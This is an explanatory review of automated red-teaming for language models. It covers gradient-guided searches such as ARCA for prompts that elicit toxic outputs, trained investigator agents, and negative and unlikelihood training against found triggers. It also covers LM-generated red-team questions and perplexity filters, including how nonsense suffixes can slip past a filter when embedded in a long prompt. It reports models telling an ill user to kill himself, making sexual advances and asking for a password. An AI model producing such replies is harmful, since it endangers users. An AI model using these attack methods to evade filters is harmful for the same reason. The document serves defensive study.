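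| GPT-2, lowercase only | 55% | 30% | 5% or less |
| GPT-J, any tokens | 58% | 50% | 5% or less |
| GPT-J, lowercase only | 41% | 26% | 5% or less |

The lowercase rule, which excludes prompts that are just lists of capitalised words, makes the search harder for every method and widens ARCA's lead. GPT-J was somewhat harder to audit than GPT-2, but the prompts ARCA found for its toxic comments were more natural, with an average log-perplexity under GPT-3 between 0.6 and 5 points lower. ARCA's successful searches for these prompts took between 2 and 12 seconds on average, depending on the length of the toxic comment, compared with about 20 seconds for GBDA.

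### Harmless prompts with toxic completions

The joint search is most useful when the auditor doesn't know what the toxic output will be. For this test, Jones and colleagues gave every token in the vocabulary its own toxicity probability, p_tox, by running a classifier on tokens one at a time. The objective was

φ(x, o) = Σᵢ log(1 − p_tox(xᵢ)) + Σᵢ log p_tox(oᵢ)

A prompt-output pair counted as a success if every prompt token had a toxicity probability below 0.01, at least one output token had one above 0.5, and the output was the model's greedy completion of the prompt.

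ARCA found such pairs on both models at every combination of lengths tested. AutoPrompt never found one in 200 random restarts per setting. When it ranks candidates for the last output token, the gradient of the log-probability is zero, so only the toxicity score affects the ranking. It therefore shortlists toxic tokens whether or not the model is likely to write them after that prompt, and re-testing doesn't help if the shortlist has no good candidates. The problem is milder at earlier output positions. This failure shows that the autoregressive term is necessary for joint search, but it is little evidence of how well AutoPrompt does its usual job of finding prompts for known answers.

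To get more readable results, the researchers fixed the opening words to name a celebrity and added the perplexity term. GPT-2 then completed some of the prompts with accusations of sexual crimes, racist descriptions or obscenities.

These examples separate innocuous prompts from toxic outputs less cleanly than the thresholds suggest, because each token is scored by itself. Several of the published prompts already contain words that refer to minors, slavery or alleged crimes, which few people would call innocuous in a sentence about a named individual. The appendix also lists "black hole" and "bull elephant" among the toxic completions, presumably because one of the words scores high out of context. Developers using this audit would need to read the results before counting them.

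### Searches that fool the judge

Jones and colleagues avoided putting a neural classifier that reads whole sentences in the objective, because ARCA returned pairs that the classifier rated as toxic but that did not show the behaviour they were after. Like a language model, a neural classifier gives wrong answers on some odd inputs, and a search that maximises its score will tend to find them.

The word-level score gives the search much less to exploit. It sums fixed per-token values from a table, so no strange combination of harmless tokens can produce a high total. Looking up these values also adds almost no time to the search. But like other word lists, the table misses text that is toxic only because of how harmless words combine. The audit therefore avoids false alarms that the search would otherwise find, but fails to detect some toxic outputs.

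The problem persists with better judges. *WeirdChat* (Chowdhury, Laidlaw and colleagues, 2026) used a large language model to check replies against detailed yes-or-no questions. The first questions for self-harm counted advice to put ice on the skin as harmful, and automated searches often exploited such errors. People then reviewed what the searches had found, and a language model revised the questions until its verdicts consistently matched the reviewers'. This seems a better use of human effort than labelling a random sample, because the search finds cases where the judge is wrong.

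### Trained investigator models

ARCA starts its search from scratch for every new target output. In *Eliciting Language Model Behaviors with Investigator Agents*, Li, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025) instead trained a language model, the "investigator", to write a prompt meant to elicit a given target. Jacob Steinhardt worked on both projects.

Because generating an output from a prompt is easier than finding a prompt for a given output, the researchers first ran the target model on many ordinary prompts and trained the investigator to predict each prompt from the reply. They then trained it with DPO to prefer whichever of two prompts made the target output more probable. Further rounds penalised prompts that earlier versions of the investigator would have written, which pushed it to find new strategies.

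On 574 harmful sentences from a public test set, Li and colleagues' investigator made the chat model Llama 3.1 8B write the exact sentence under greedy decoding in 98.8% of cases, counting the best of 25 prompts. The typical successful prompt contained the target sentence and told the model to repeat it. ARCA's ban on shared tokens rules out such prompts, so this rate is not directly comparable with ARCA's results, which were weak for three-token comments. ARCA's hits reveal more about what a model has learned, because they show it going from other words to an insult by itself rather than repeating a threat on request.

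The investigator is more informative when the target is a description instead of a sentence. In that case, the researchers split the search between two models. One proposes an output that fits the description, and the other finds a prompt for that output. They also tried optimising the prompt directly against the judge's score, but in a test on ordinary descriptions this gave an average log-score of −1.13, no better than before the DPO training. The two-stage method reached −0.70. This supports the case for joint search in ARCA, since choosing the output explicitly worked better than trying to influence it through the prompt.

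With 25 attempts per target, the full method elicited 85% of a set of common misconceptions and 81% of a set of behaviours taken from a manual of mental disorders. The investigator trained only on reversed pairs reached 82% and 76%. The later optimisation therefore added only 3 and 5 percentage points, and most of the success came from learning to guess plausible prompts and having many attempts.

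Very rare behaviours are harder to train for, because nearly every prompt gets no reward. The talk *Scalable Oversight and Understanding* describes a smoother reward called the propensity bound, which uses samples from a separate model. According to a summary by the research lab Transluce on 3Blue1Brown's *3b1b Talent* page, the propensity bound is a lower bound on how often and how strongly a model's responses meet a description. ARCA doesn't estimate how often a behaviour occurs, because it uses a single greedy completion.

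*Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs* (2026) avoids training an inverter for each model by using diffusion language models, which learn the joint distribution of prompts and responses. Given a fixed harmful response, such a model can fill in a prompt that might have led to it.

### What the newer audits find

ARCA found short fragments that GPT-2 and GPT-J completed with a few offensive words. The 2026 audits mostly look for complete questions that an ordinary user might ask a chatbot, and they often find something worse.

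Chowdhury and colleagues catalogued more than 1,300 patterns of unexpected behaviour in six open-weight models. They used a white-box search that evolves prompts towards a behaviour and a black-box search that generates and tests prompts in bulk. One model answered a question about cleaning kitchen tiles with a sexual advance, and another encouraged a seriously ill user to kill himself to save his family money. A third replied in Russian to a question in English. An earlier search for language switches with ARCA found French and German prompts that GPT-2 continued in English, though most were jumbles of word fragments. When Chowdhury and colleagues sampled many replies to each kind of prompt, some behaviours appeared in about 1% of replies and others in nearly all of them.

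Rahn, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Abstractive Red-Teaming of Language Model Character*, search for categories of question rather than individual prompts. Erik Jones, ARCA's lead author, also contributed to this work. A category might be questions in a certain language about a certain subject. For each category, they generate many realistic questions, put them to the target model and average the scores for how badly the replies break a rule. A filter penalises questions that ask for bad behaviour, which serves the same purpose as the harmless-prompt score in ARCA. They tested seven models against 12 rules. The failures included sexist jokes in reply to a request for funny course names and fearmongering about migrants in reply to a question about the disadvantages of Paris.

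For a developer, a category of questions is more useful than a single string. If 30% of the replies in a category break a rule, the next user who asks a similar question has a real chance of seeing a bad reply, whereas an ARCA prompt may stop working after one word changes. ARCA is still better for checking whether some prompt can make the model produce a particular sentence. It also needs only an objective and a few seconds of computing, while the newer methods need several trained models and a good judge.

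### What hits and misses show

When the search finds a prompt, anyone with the model can rerun it under greedy decoding and get the same output. Reproducing the output does not show that a user will ever type the prompt. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) argues that prompt optimisation in general, including ARCA, can find failures too rare to matter in practice, and can miss real ones by searching the wrong kind of input or stopping short of the best solution.

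They propose estimating the risk from ordinary sampling. For each of a few hundred test questions, they measure the probability pᵢ that a reply shows the bad behaviour, even if no sampled reply did. If users ask n questions and get one reply to each, the chance of at least one bad reply is

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ)

If each of a million questions has a one-in-a-million chance of causing a failure, the chance of at least one failure is about 63%, so a model can pass a test of a thousand questions and still be likely to fail in use. The method extrapolates from the ten highest probabilities in the test set to predict the highest in a much larger set. When the researchers used 900 questions to forecast the highest probability among 90,000, 86% of their forecasts for dangerous chemical and biological information were within a factor of ten. The forecasts assume that the test questions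 come from the same distribution as users' questions, but nonsense triggers do not.

*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) similarly estimates the probability of severe behaviour, here excessive use of computing resources, with as few as 200 evaluations. The estimate applies to a distribution of prompts that the researchers construct, so it is better suited to comparing models than to predicting what users will see.

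A successful search shows that a model can produce a given output, but a failed search is much weaker evidence that it can't. Jones and colleagues describe certifying that a model lacks a failure as an unsolved problem. Like gibbs-enum, ARCA often misses reachable targets. Its normalised success rate of 58% means it failed on many targets that some run had reached.

In *GPT, But Backwards*, Skapars, Manino and colleagues (2025) try to measure how often a search fails to find a prompt that exists. They credit ARCA as the first audit by inversion. Their own search, SODA, uses a continuous relaxation with frequent resets to try to recover the exact prompt behind an output. When all three methods had the model's full next-token scores, SODA recovered 79.5% of random prompts of up to ten tokens given to a 33-million-parameter model, compared with 11.8% for GCG and 10.1% for ARCA. With 25 tokens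 of output text and no scores, SODA recovered only 3.6% and ARCA 1.6%. Exact recovery is a stricter test than an audit needs, since any prompt that produces the output is enough for an auditor.

Because SODA finds 90% of random four-token prompts within 1,000 steps, Skapars and colleagues argue that a failed search gives 90% confidence that no four-token prompt produced the output. But the confidence depends on how likely the auditor thought such a prompt was before the search. If she thought there was a 90% chance that one existed, a failed search lowers that to 0.09 / (0.09 + 0.10), or about 47%. The 90% detection rate also requires the scores from the original run, which don't exist for a toxic sentence that nobody has yet seen the model write.

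Like ARCA, *BLOOM-WILT* (Skapars and Manino, 2026) works on both sides of a conversation. It revises the user's messages from round to round and steers the model's replies by mixing its next-token probabilities with those it gives when told to show the target behaviour. This beat the standard audit in 30 of 32 pairings of four models with eight behaviours, without making the replies less probable. In their post on *BLOOM-WILT*, Skapars and Manino report that it also overturned the earlier safety ranking of the models. A developer who used the earlier audit to choose a model might therefore have picked a less safe one.

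*Audit tools of the trade* (2026) tested whether extra material helps a language model that acts as auditor. Giving it a codebase lowered the average rate at which it elicited reward hacking, while giving it transcripts raised the rate. Neither had a consistent effect on harmful compliance or flattery. Researchers can also measure what an auditor misses by planting failures in the models it examines. In *AuditBench* (2026), an investigator agent examines each model 16 times with each set of tools, so the researchers can count how often it misses the planted behaviour.

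## The view that found strings are useful training negatives

A model trained on friendly technical-support chats can give an insult a higher probability per word than it gives a real reply. He and Glass attribute this to the training method. They argue that a model learns "what to say" from its data but not "what not to say", and that because it generalises, it also produces sentences that people consider malicious. On the technical-support data, more than 70% of the malicious replies for which they found plausible triggers did not appear in the training text, so deleting bad sentences from the data would not have prevented most of them.

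At each step, ordinary training raises the score of the word that comes next in the data and lowers the score of every other word in proportion to its probability. If the data contain "I can help you", then "I can assist you" and a threat both become slightly less likely. Training treats the synonym and the threat the same way because neither came next in the data. A training negative distinguishes them by marking the threat as something to avoid. He and Glass compare this to the way parents teach a child to speak, partly by example and partly by pointing out that a sentence was rude.

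Supporters of this view want developers to search for bad replies because ordinary tests are likely to miss rare failures. A search targets the inputs on which the model does worst. The developer can train the model against the input and reply found this way, then search for the next pair. The researchers He and Glass prefer plausible inputs, but they also trained against nonsense ones, hoping that making a reply unlikely after one input would make it unlikely after others.

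Adolphs, Gao and colleagues (2022) make a similar case about larger dialogue models in *The CRINGE Loss*. They argue that training on even very large amounts of good text leaves problems that a relatively small amount of negative data can reduce.

### The detection study

For their first study, He and Glass wrote about 200 malicious sentences, including insults, threats and refusals to help. They expanded the list to 1,000 by adding openings such as "oh" or "I think" to these sentences. The hit rates were therefore measured on far fewer than 1,000 distinct sentences. Among the hits for one model, one statement of dislike appears in five versions that differ only in the opening or a full stop.

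They trained LSTM dialogue models on three datasets. The Ubuntu data are chat logs in which volunteers help users with the Ubuntu operating system, and the Switchboard data are transcripts of telephone conversations on set topics. Both are mostly friendly, while OpenSubtitles, a collection of film subtitles, contains many abusive lines. For each dataset, one model compressed the user's sentence into a single summary, and another used attention, which gives a model access to the individual words of the input. Every model received only the previous sentence of the conversation.

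A greedy hit is a target that the model outputs under greedy decoding. An average hit is a target whose mean log-probability per word passes a threshold taken from real replies. A minimum hit is a target in which every word passes that threshold, including the end-of-sentence marker. For the attention model on Ubuntu, the threshold is −3.93, or a probability of about 2% per word.

The average criterion can accept a sentence even if its offensive word is very unlikely. Suppose a five-word reply has four common words with a probability of 0.2 each and an insult with a probability of 0.0001. The mean log-probability is (4 × −1.61 − 9.21) / 5 = −3.13, which passes easily. The minimum criterion rejects this reply because the insult's probability is too low.

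Both criteria also have a stricter version that requires the input to be plausible. For Ubuntu, this means an average probability of at least about one in 62 per word under a separate language model. The attention models had the following hit rates on the malicious list.

| Data | Greedy | Minimum, any input | Minimum, plausible input | Average, any input | Average, plausible input |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
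| Ubuntu | 0% | 16.7% | 10.2% | 57.7% | 49.2% |
| Switchboard | 0% | 0.1% | 0% | 20.8% | 19.6% |
| OpenSubtitles | 6.6% | 29.4% | 9.8% | 73.5% | 60.8% |

The models without attention had similar or slightly lower rates. On Ubuntu, about three fifths of the minimum hits remain when the input must be plausible, compared with a third on OpenSubtitles. Some Ubuntu triggers look like real questions. For example, a question about how to change a password triggers a reply that asks for the user's password.

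Only the greedy hits are replies the models wrote. The 16.7% is the share of targets whose words passed a probability threshold. It doesn't measure how often the model insults people, even in conversations that begin with a trigger.

He and Glass estimate how often a malicious reply might appear. They repeated the count with a looser criterion that halves the required probability per word, and the rate of minimum hits with plausible inputs on Ubuntu rose from 10.2% to 15.2%. They call this kind of increase alarming, reasoning that if drawing a proper reply of L words takes T samples, drawing a malicious one takes T × 2ᴸ, which is 64 times as many for six words. But this compares the malicious reply with one particular proper reply, which is itself very unlikely. There are vastly more proper replies than malicious ones, so the comparison is a poor guide to how often a user would see any malicious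 reply.

The study also tested a control list of 500 random sequences of common words. The search produced no hits of any kind on this list, even with the looser threshold, so it can't make these models favour arbitrary text. This suggests that the malicious hits reflect something the models learned. However, the control is fairly weak, because the random sequences were ungrammatical and any decent language model gives such text a low probability. Harmless sentences unrelated to the training data would have been a better comparison.

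### The negative-training loop

The second study by He and Glass adapts the detection method to repair a model. It starts with a trained dialogue model and a list of malicious targets.

1. Take a target and search for a trigger with gibbs-enum, the gradient-guided search from the first study.
2. If the pair counts as a hit, change the model's weights to lower the log-probability of the target after that trigger.
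3. Take an ordinary example from the original training data and change the weights to raise the log-probability of its reply.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the pair is no longer a hit.
5. Go on to the next target. At the end of the list, start again with new searches on the changed model.

He and Glass ran 20 passes through the list. Step 3 preserves the model's ability to hold a conversation. Its updates had a tenth of the weight of the negative updates on Ubuntu and the same weight on the other two datasets. Step 5 matters because many triggers can produce the same reply, and suppressing the reply after one trigger may leave it likely after another.

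With at most five sweeps and five random starts, each search tested up to 37,500 candidate inputs, compared with up to 750,000 in the detection study. Searching for all 500 targets 20 times could still take 375 million forward passes, although many searches stop early. That is feasible for a small LSTM but would take a very large amount of compute for a large model.

He and Glass derive their update from a general objective, the expected number of bad replies:

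R(θ) = average over inputs x of Σ_y P(y | x) c(x, y)

Here θ stands for the model's weights, and c is 1 if the reply y is bad for the input x and 0 otherwise. The gradient of P is P times the gradient of log P, so

∇R(θ) = average over x of Σ_y P(y | x) c(x, y) ∇log P(y | x)

This formula weights each bad reply by its probability, but the loop doesn't, because its replies come from a fixed list rather than from sampling. A reply with a probability of one in a trillion gets the same kind of update as one that the model gives every day. Eliminating such a rare reply would barely reduce the expected number of insults, so the loop makes more sense as protection against the worst case than as a way to lower that number.

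Negative training also differs from adversarial training, in which a developer pairs an adversarial input with the correct answer. He and Glass never specify what the model should reply to a trigger. This makes the examples easy to produce, since nobody has to write a good answer to a nonsensical question, but it doesn't control which other replies become more likely when the bad one is suppressed.

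### Hit rates after training

He and Glass wrote two lists of 500 malicious targets, one for training and one for testing, with no sentences in common. They also used a paraphrasing model to extend the training list to 1,000 and then 2,500 targets. The table gives the results for searches that allowed any input. On Switchboard they used average hits, because very few targets met the minimum criterion.

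| Data and criterion | Targets used in training | Hits on training list | Hits on held-out list | Perplexity on ordinary replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ubuntu, minimum | none | 16.4% | 12.6% | 59.5 |
| Ubuntu, minimum | 500 | 0% | 2% | 60.4 |
| Ubuntu, minimum | 2,500 | 0.04% | 0% | 62.1 |
| Switchboard, average | none | 27.8% | 27.6% | 42.8 |
| Switchboard, average | 500 | 3.8% | 13.4% | 42.9 |
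| Switchboard, average | 2,500 | 1.3% | 2.6% | 43.5 |
| OpenSubtitles, minimum | none | 40.7% | 36.6% | 70.8 |
| OpenSubtitles, minimum | 500 | 5.8% | 12.2% | 77.9 |
| OpenSubtitles, minimum | 2,500 | 4.8% | 6% | 74.1 |

The Ubuntu result is the best evidence for the view that triggers are useful training negatives. Before training, the search hit 63 of the 500 held-out targets. After training on the other list, it hit ten, and adding paraphrases to the training reduced this to zero. Perplexity rose by only 1.6% without paraphrases and 4.4% with them. In searches for plausible inputs, held-out hits fell from 5.2% to 1.4% without paraphrases and to 0% with them.

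Generalisation was weaker on Switchboard. Training on 500 targets removed most of the hits on the training list but only about half of those on the held-out list, and the paraphrases removed many of the remaining hits. On OpenSubtitles, hits persisted even on the training list. A likely reason is that film subtitles contain a lot of abuse, so some of the positive updates on the ordinary examples in step 3 taught the model what the negative updates were meant to remove. Perplexity on OpenSubtitles was also erratic, rising by 10% with 500 targets but falling slightly below its starting value with 1,000.

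This test holds out only the target sentences. Training and testing use the same search method with the same settings, so the results don't show whether a longer search, a different algorithm or a determined person would still find triggers. The held-out sentences also closely resemble the training ones, and several differ from a training target only by an added intensifier or by being phrased as a question. The test does show that the model learned more than a ban on 500 exact sentences.

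Training can eliminate a minimum hit without making the target sentence much less likely. A pair stops counting as a hit when the probability of any one word falls below the threshold, which is about 1.7% for the Ubuntu model in this study. If five words have a probability of 2% each and training lowers one of them to 1.6%, the pair no longer counts, although the sentence is only a fifth less likely. The actual reductions seem to have been larger, since He and Glass found that nearly every word in the held-out OpenSubtitles targets they examined had become less likely.

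He and Glass also checked how the training affected ordinary conversation. For normal inputs, the ten most probable replies before and after training overlapped by more than 90%. They regard this as a success because they wanted to change behaviour only on adversarial inputs. A user who never typed anything like a trigger would therefore have noticed almost no difference.

### Search and training as a min-max game

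Because the 2019 search for universal triggers minimises the unlikelihood loss with its sign reversed, the search and the training fit together exactly. Heidenreich and Williams (2021), in *The Earth Is Flat and the Sun Is Not a Star*, use the simplest version of the search, without any user text after the trigger. The unlikelihood loss for target outputs y after a trigger s is then

U(θ, s) = −average over y of Σᵢ log(1 − p(yᵢ | s, y₁, …, yᵢ₋₁))

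The search maximises U over s, while unlikelihood training minimises it over the weights θ. If a developer does both, the problem becomes

minimise over θ the maximum over s of U(θ, s)

The search picks the trigger that maximizes U for the current weights, and training changes the weights to reduce U for that trigger. The search then runs again on the new weights. In practice, a developer would add the ordinary training loss to U, as He and Glass do in their step 3, because a model that produced only random words would also have a low U.

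A search gives only a lower bound on the inner maximum, so the maximum may be high even when the search fails. There may also be many triggers. To test whether triggers could make GPT-2 write about controversial subjects, Heidenreich and Williams generated 50 different ones for each combination of topic and stance. For vaccination and climate change, on average, 73% to 88% of a trigger's samples were on topic. Training against a few such strings would help only if the effect carried over to the others or if new searches kept finding the ones that remained.

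He and Glass do the same with log P(y | x), which their search raises and their training lowers. The two scores rank single tokens in the same order because both rise with the token's probability p, but they differ greatly in how strongly they change the weights during training.

### How hard each loss pushes

If z is the bad token's score before softmax (its logit) and p its probability, then dp/dz = p(1 − p). The chain rule then gives the pull on the score for each loss:

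for log p: (1/p) × p(1 − p) = 1 − p

for −log(1 − p): (1/(1 − p)) × p(1 − p) = p

| Probability of the bad token | Pull from log p | Pull from unlikelihood |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.999 | 0.001 |
| 0.017 | 0.983 | 0.017 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.9 |

When a token has probability 0.001, He and Glass's loss pushes its score down 999 times as hard as unlikelihood does. At 0.017, roughly the threshold for a hit on Ubuntu, it pushes 58 times as hard. The replies that gibbs-enum finds consist largely of such improbable words, so unlikelihood training with the same learning rate would hardly have made them less likely. Unlikelihood suits the problem Welleck and colleagues designed it for, because a model stuck in a repetitive loop gives the repeated words high probabilities.

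Another problem is that log p falls without limit as p approaches 0, so there is always more to gain from making a bad reply even less likely. *RIFT* (2026), a paper on fine-tuning with negative samples, proves that the gradient with respect to p becomes infinite in this limit and warns that training can then destroy what the model learned from good examples. The gradient with respect to the score stays below 1, because the factor p(1 − p) cancels the infinity, but it doesn't shrink toward 0. He and Glass use a stopping rule to avoid pushing endlessly, so a pair gets no more negative updates once it is no longer a hit. Unlikelihood needs no such rule because its gradient with respect to the score shrinks along with p.

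The two methods also affect the other tokens differently. Descending on log p raises the score of every other token j by an amount proportional to its probability pⱼ. For unlikelihood, the amount is pⱼ × p/(1 − p), as *Offline Exploration-Aware Fine-Tuning for Long-Chain Mathematical Reasoning* (2026) derives. These increases total only p, because the other tokens' probabilities add up to 1 − p. The paper nevertheless attributes unstable training to the ratio p/(1 − p), which grows without limit as p approaches 1.

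### Damage to frequent words

In early runs, He and Glass found that negative training made common words less likely even in normal conversation, especially when the ordinary examples had a small weight. Almost every malicious target in their list contains a word such as "you" or "I", and all contain the end marker. The word "you" receives negative updates from hundreds of targets, while a distinctive insult might receive them from only a handful. The updates probably spread to ordinary sentences because the model uses the same parameters to score "you" in every context.

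They tried to fix this by applying no negative gradient to the end marker or to the words "you", "I", "me", "are", "to" and "do". In a target such as "I hate you", only "hate" gets a negative update. This reduced the problem, but nearly every word in the targets still lost probability, including harmless words that were not on the list. He and Glass would prefer a model that learned to avoid only the offensive part of a sentence, and they leave open whether negative training can teach "manners" in this sense.

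Unlikelihood loss would weight the words in a reply differently. Suppose a malicious reply contains a pronoun with a probability of 0.6 and an insult with a probability of 0.001. Minimizing log p pushes the pronoun down with a strength of 0.4 and the insult with a strength of 0.999, so within this one reply it mostly targets the insult, as it should. Unlikelihood loss pushes them down with strengths of 0.6 and 0.001, so it penalizes the pronoun 600 times as hard as the insult. Switching to unlikelihood loss would therefore protect common words only where they were already improbable.

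A more flexible remedy is to give each token its own weight. Li, Roller and colleagues (2019), in *Don't Say That! Making Inconsistent Dialogue Unlikely with Unlikelihood Training*, include such a weight in their loss:

−Σₜ β(yₜ) log(1 − p(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁))

He and Glass's rule amounts to setting β to 0 for seven tokens and 1 for the rest, though they apply it to log p. In one experiment, Li and colleagues instead based β on how much more often the model used a word than people did. This reduced the model's use of the most common words by nine percentage points, to the human rate. So a loss that lowers the probability of common words can be useful, provided the model overuses them.

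Pei, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Negative Self-Distillation*, choose the tokens automatically. They train models to avoid careless mathematical reasoning, and noticed that an unlikelihood loss acts most strongly on punctuation and other tokens about which the model is almost certain. Their method computes each token's probability with and without an instruction to reason badly. It penalises a token only if that instruction makes it more likely, in proportion to the increase. Together with a bounded version of the loss, this raised the average score on seven mathematics benchmarks by between 2.3 and 7.5 points, depending on the model. A developer could make the same comparison with and without a trigger, so words that the trigger doesn't make more likely would not be penalised, and nobody would have to write a list.

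He and Glass had similar trouble when they used negative training against boring replies. They didn't need to search for these because the models gave them constantly. The Switchboard model gave its most common reply to 37.4% of test inputs. Negative training cut this to 9.8%, but at first it also produced long, ungrammatical replies, because every negative example had penalised the end marker. Removing this penalty entirely made the replies extremely short, so they settled on a tenth of the usual penalty. Human raters compared 300 pairs of replies for each dataset. On Switchboard they preferred the new reply in 36.4% of pairs and the old one in 18.3%, with ties in the rest. On OpenSubtitles the figures were 22.6% and 19.0%, a difference too small to mean much with 300 pairs.

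### Where the probability goes

Because probabilities must add up to 1, lowering a bad token's probability raises the total for the other tokens, but they don't all gain when the bad token was already unlikely. Suppose a model assigns a probability of 0.9 to a standard reply, 0.099 to a less common but polite one, and 0.001 to an insult. One step of gradient descent on the insult's log probability, with a step size of 1 on the scores, lowers the insult's score by 0.999, raises the standard reply's by 0.9 and raises the less common reply's by 0.099. After softmax, the probabilities are 0.953 for the standard reply, 0.047 for the less common one and 0.00016 for the insult. The insult is now much less likely, but the less common reply has also lost more than half its probability to the standard one.

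*Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) calls this the squeezing effect. The less likely the penalised output was at the start, the more probability moves from the other outputs to the most likely one. *Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) reproduces the effect in a simple softmax classifier, so it does not depend on language or a particular network. This is a problem for training on searched triggers, because the search is designed to find replies that are very unlikely in normal use. With unlikelihood, the same step would have changed all three probabilities by less than 0.0001, which avoids the squeezing but leaves the insult about as likely as before.

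The positive updates in He and Glass's loop work against squeezing by repeatedly raising the probability of varied replies from real conversations. The 90% overlap between the best replies before and after training suggests that these updates worked for ordinary inputs, but it isn't evidence of how the models now reply to a trigger. *Gradient-Gated DPO* reduces the negative push smoothly as an output's probability falls below a chosen level. He and Glass's rule of stopping at the hit threshold serves the same purpose more crudely.

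Adolphs and colleagues deal with the question of where the probability should go by giving the model an alternative. For each token of a bad reply, they draw a different token from the model's own top predictions and train the model to score it above the bad one. The loss is

log(1 + exp(z_bad − z_alternative))

The contrastive loss lowers the bad token's score and raises the alternative's by the same amount. The researchers tested it on a 400-million-parameter dialogue model trained on Reddit conversations, where people often answer abuse with abuse. When they gave the model toxic comments by Wikipedia users, a safety classifier rated 59.4% of its original replies as safe. Unlikelihood training raised this to 86.7%, and the contrastive loss raised it to 94.5%. In a further round, the model replied to the training prompts, a classifier labelled the replies, and the researchers added them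 to the training data. The share of safe replies then reached 99.9%, with no loss of quality on ordinary conversation.

The last figure is somewhat inflated because the same classifier labelled the replies for training and scored the test. Adolphs and colleagues therefore repeated the evaluation with Perspective API and again found a large improvement. The experiment is good evidence that a model can learn from examples of what not to say, but these examples came from people's comments and the model's own replies to them, so collecting them didn't require a gradient-guided search for triggers.

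## The view that nonsense strings only show brittleness

Adolphs and colleagues collected their training negatives without searching over tokens. In 2022, Perez and colleagues at DeepMind also avoided such a search. They explained that they wanted test questions a user might plausibly ask, and that gradient-guided searches were returning gibberish.

The case against nonsense strings combines three claims, each of which needs its own evidence. The first is that the strings are unrepresentative, because hardly any user types gibberish. The second is that they are uninformative. Perez and colleagues note that earlier work had not examined whether such strings help to explain where and why a model is harmful. A developer who finds one doesn't know which topic or training document to look at. The third is that the strings are easy to block, which comes from research on input filters, not from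 Perez and colleagues.

The criticism that triggers are uninformative was fair for toxic text in 2022, but it is too broad for triggers in general. Wallace and colleagues found a one-word trigger for a classifier, "nobody", which is readable and points to a general habit of the model. Whether gibberish triggers also carry meaning for the model is a separate question.

### Half a million generated questions

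Perez and colleagues used Gopher, a DeepMind language model with 280 billion parameters, both as the chatbot under test and to write the test questions. Each role had its own handwritten prompt, and the one for writing questions began a numbered list of questions to ask someone. They sampled 500,000 different questions and collected the chatbot's replies. A smaller model, trained on conversations in which people had tried to provoke a chatbot, judged each reply. It rated 18,444 of the replies (3.7%) as offensive.

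The researchers could sort the failures by subject because the questions were readable. In several groups, the chatbot went along when asked to imagine acting without consequences or to state an inappropriate preference. One possible remedy is to add examples to the prompt or training data in which a speaker rejects the premise of a question. The researchers also traced one offensive joke to the training data, where it appeared 546 times, so a developer could delete it. Of the 100 phrases most strongly associated with offensive replies, 37 did not appear in a dataset that paid human testers had written.

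The generated questions were also less often offensive than the human testers' questions (about 2.3% versus 36%). Since 3.7% of the replies were offensive, more than a third of those replies must have followed inoffensive questions. A nonsense trigger can't provide this kind of evidence about ordinary conversation.

Perez and colleagues could also change the subject of the test by rewriting the prompt. For example, they generated question templates, filled in the names of thousands of groups of people, and found that the chatbot was offensive about some groups far more often than others. In a trigger search, the developer chooses the target output but has little control over the input.

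The 3.7% doesn't measure how often users would have seen offensive replies, because a language model wrote the questions from a single prompt, and they may differ a lot from what people ask a chatbot. Perez and colleagues acknowledge that this model has biases, and they warn that a failure found in only a few test cases may be more common in actual use.

### The "invisible" questions

To get more offensive replies, the researchers trained the question writer by reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model to increase a reward. The reward for each question was −log(1 − r), where r was the classifier's probability that the reply was offensive. A penalty for drifting from the original model was supposed to stop the question writer from repeating one successful question. With the weakest penalty, more than 40% of the replies were offensive, but 78% of the questions contained the word "invisible".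 They typically asked what the chatbot would do if nobody could see it.

Well-formed language therefore doesn't guarantee good coverage. The trained question writer found failures about eleven times as often as the untrained one, but most of its questions tested the same weakness. Used as training negatives, they would mostly have trained the chatbot against that one weakness. The questions are worded like something a person could easily ask, but they aren't very representative, because few users ask about invisibility.

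Even so, this collapse is less of a problem than a list of gibberish would be, because a developer can spot it by counting words and can easily see the weakness by reading the questions. The original 500,000 questions had already revealed the same weakness in other forms. A stronger penalty also produced questions about as difficult and varied as those written by the paid human testers. The developer has to choose between a high rate of failures and a wide range of them.

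Perez and colleagues object to the nonsense strings but support training on negative examples. They suggest unlikelihood training on the questions that elicited offensive replies, and cite He and Glass's results as evidence that it reduces such replies. They also propose training the question writer and the chatbot together, so that new questions keep exposing the remaining failures. This is the same min-max game as for triggers, with sentences in place of nonsense strings. They also encourage white-box searches for realistic inputs, so a gradient-guided search that returned ordinary questions would answer their objection.

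### Blocking nonsense with a perplexity filter

A perplexity filter runs a language model over the user's prompt and blocks it if the average negative log-probability per token exceeds a threshold T:

−(1/n) Σᵢ log p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁) > T

A short string can escape this filter inside a long prompt. If 20 nonsense tokens average 9 on this scale and the 180 ordinary tokens around them average 3, the whole prompt averages only 3.6. A windowed filter scores the prompt in short chunks and blocks it if any chunk exceeds the threshold, so a chunk made up of the nonsense tokens would still score 9.

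*Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* (Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues, 2023) tested both filters against 20-token strings from GCG. At most 1% of the prompts containing these strings passed the plain filter, and none passed the windowed one. But averaged over five models, the plain filter also flagged 6.3% of harmless instructions, and the windowed filter flagged 8.9%. Jain and colleagues consider refusing so many ordinary prompts untenable, and suggest sending flagged prompts to further checks instead.

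The false alarms matter even more when attacks are rare. If 100 out of a million prompts contain a nonsense string, a filter that catches all of them but has a 6.3% false-alarm rate also flags about 63,000 harmless prompts, so only about one in 630 flagged prompts is an attack.

Ordinary text can have a high perplexity for many reasons. In *Revisiting Character-level Adversarial Attacks for Language Models* (2024), doubling the last letter of a four-word sentence praising a film raised its perplexity under GPT-2 from 137 to 1,045, whereas replacing "good" with "bad" raised it only to 237. According to *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025), code, web addresses and mathematics may also cause false alarms in perplexity filters. In *Exploring and Developing a Pre-Model Safeguard with Draft Models* (2026), a perplexity filter still wrongly flagged 12% of harmless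 prompts, compared with 2% for another prompt filter.

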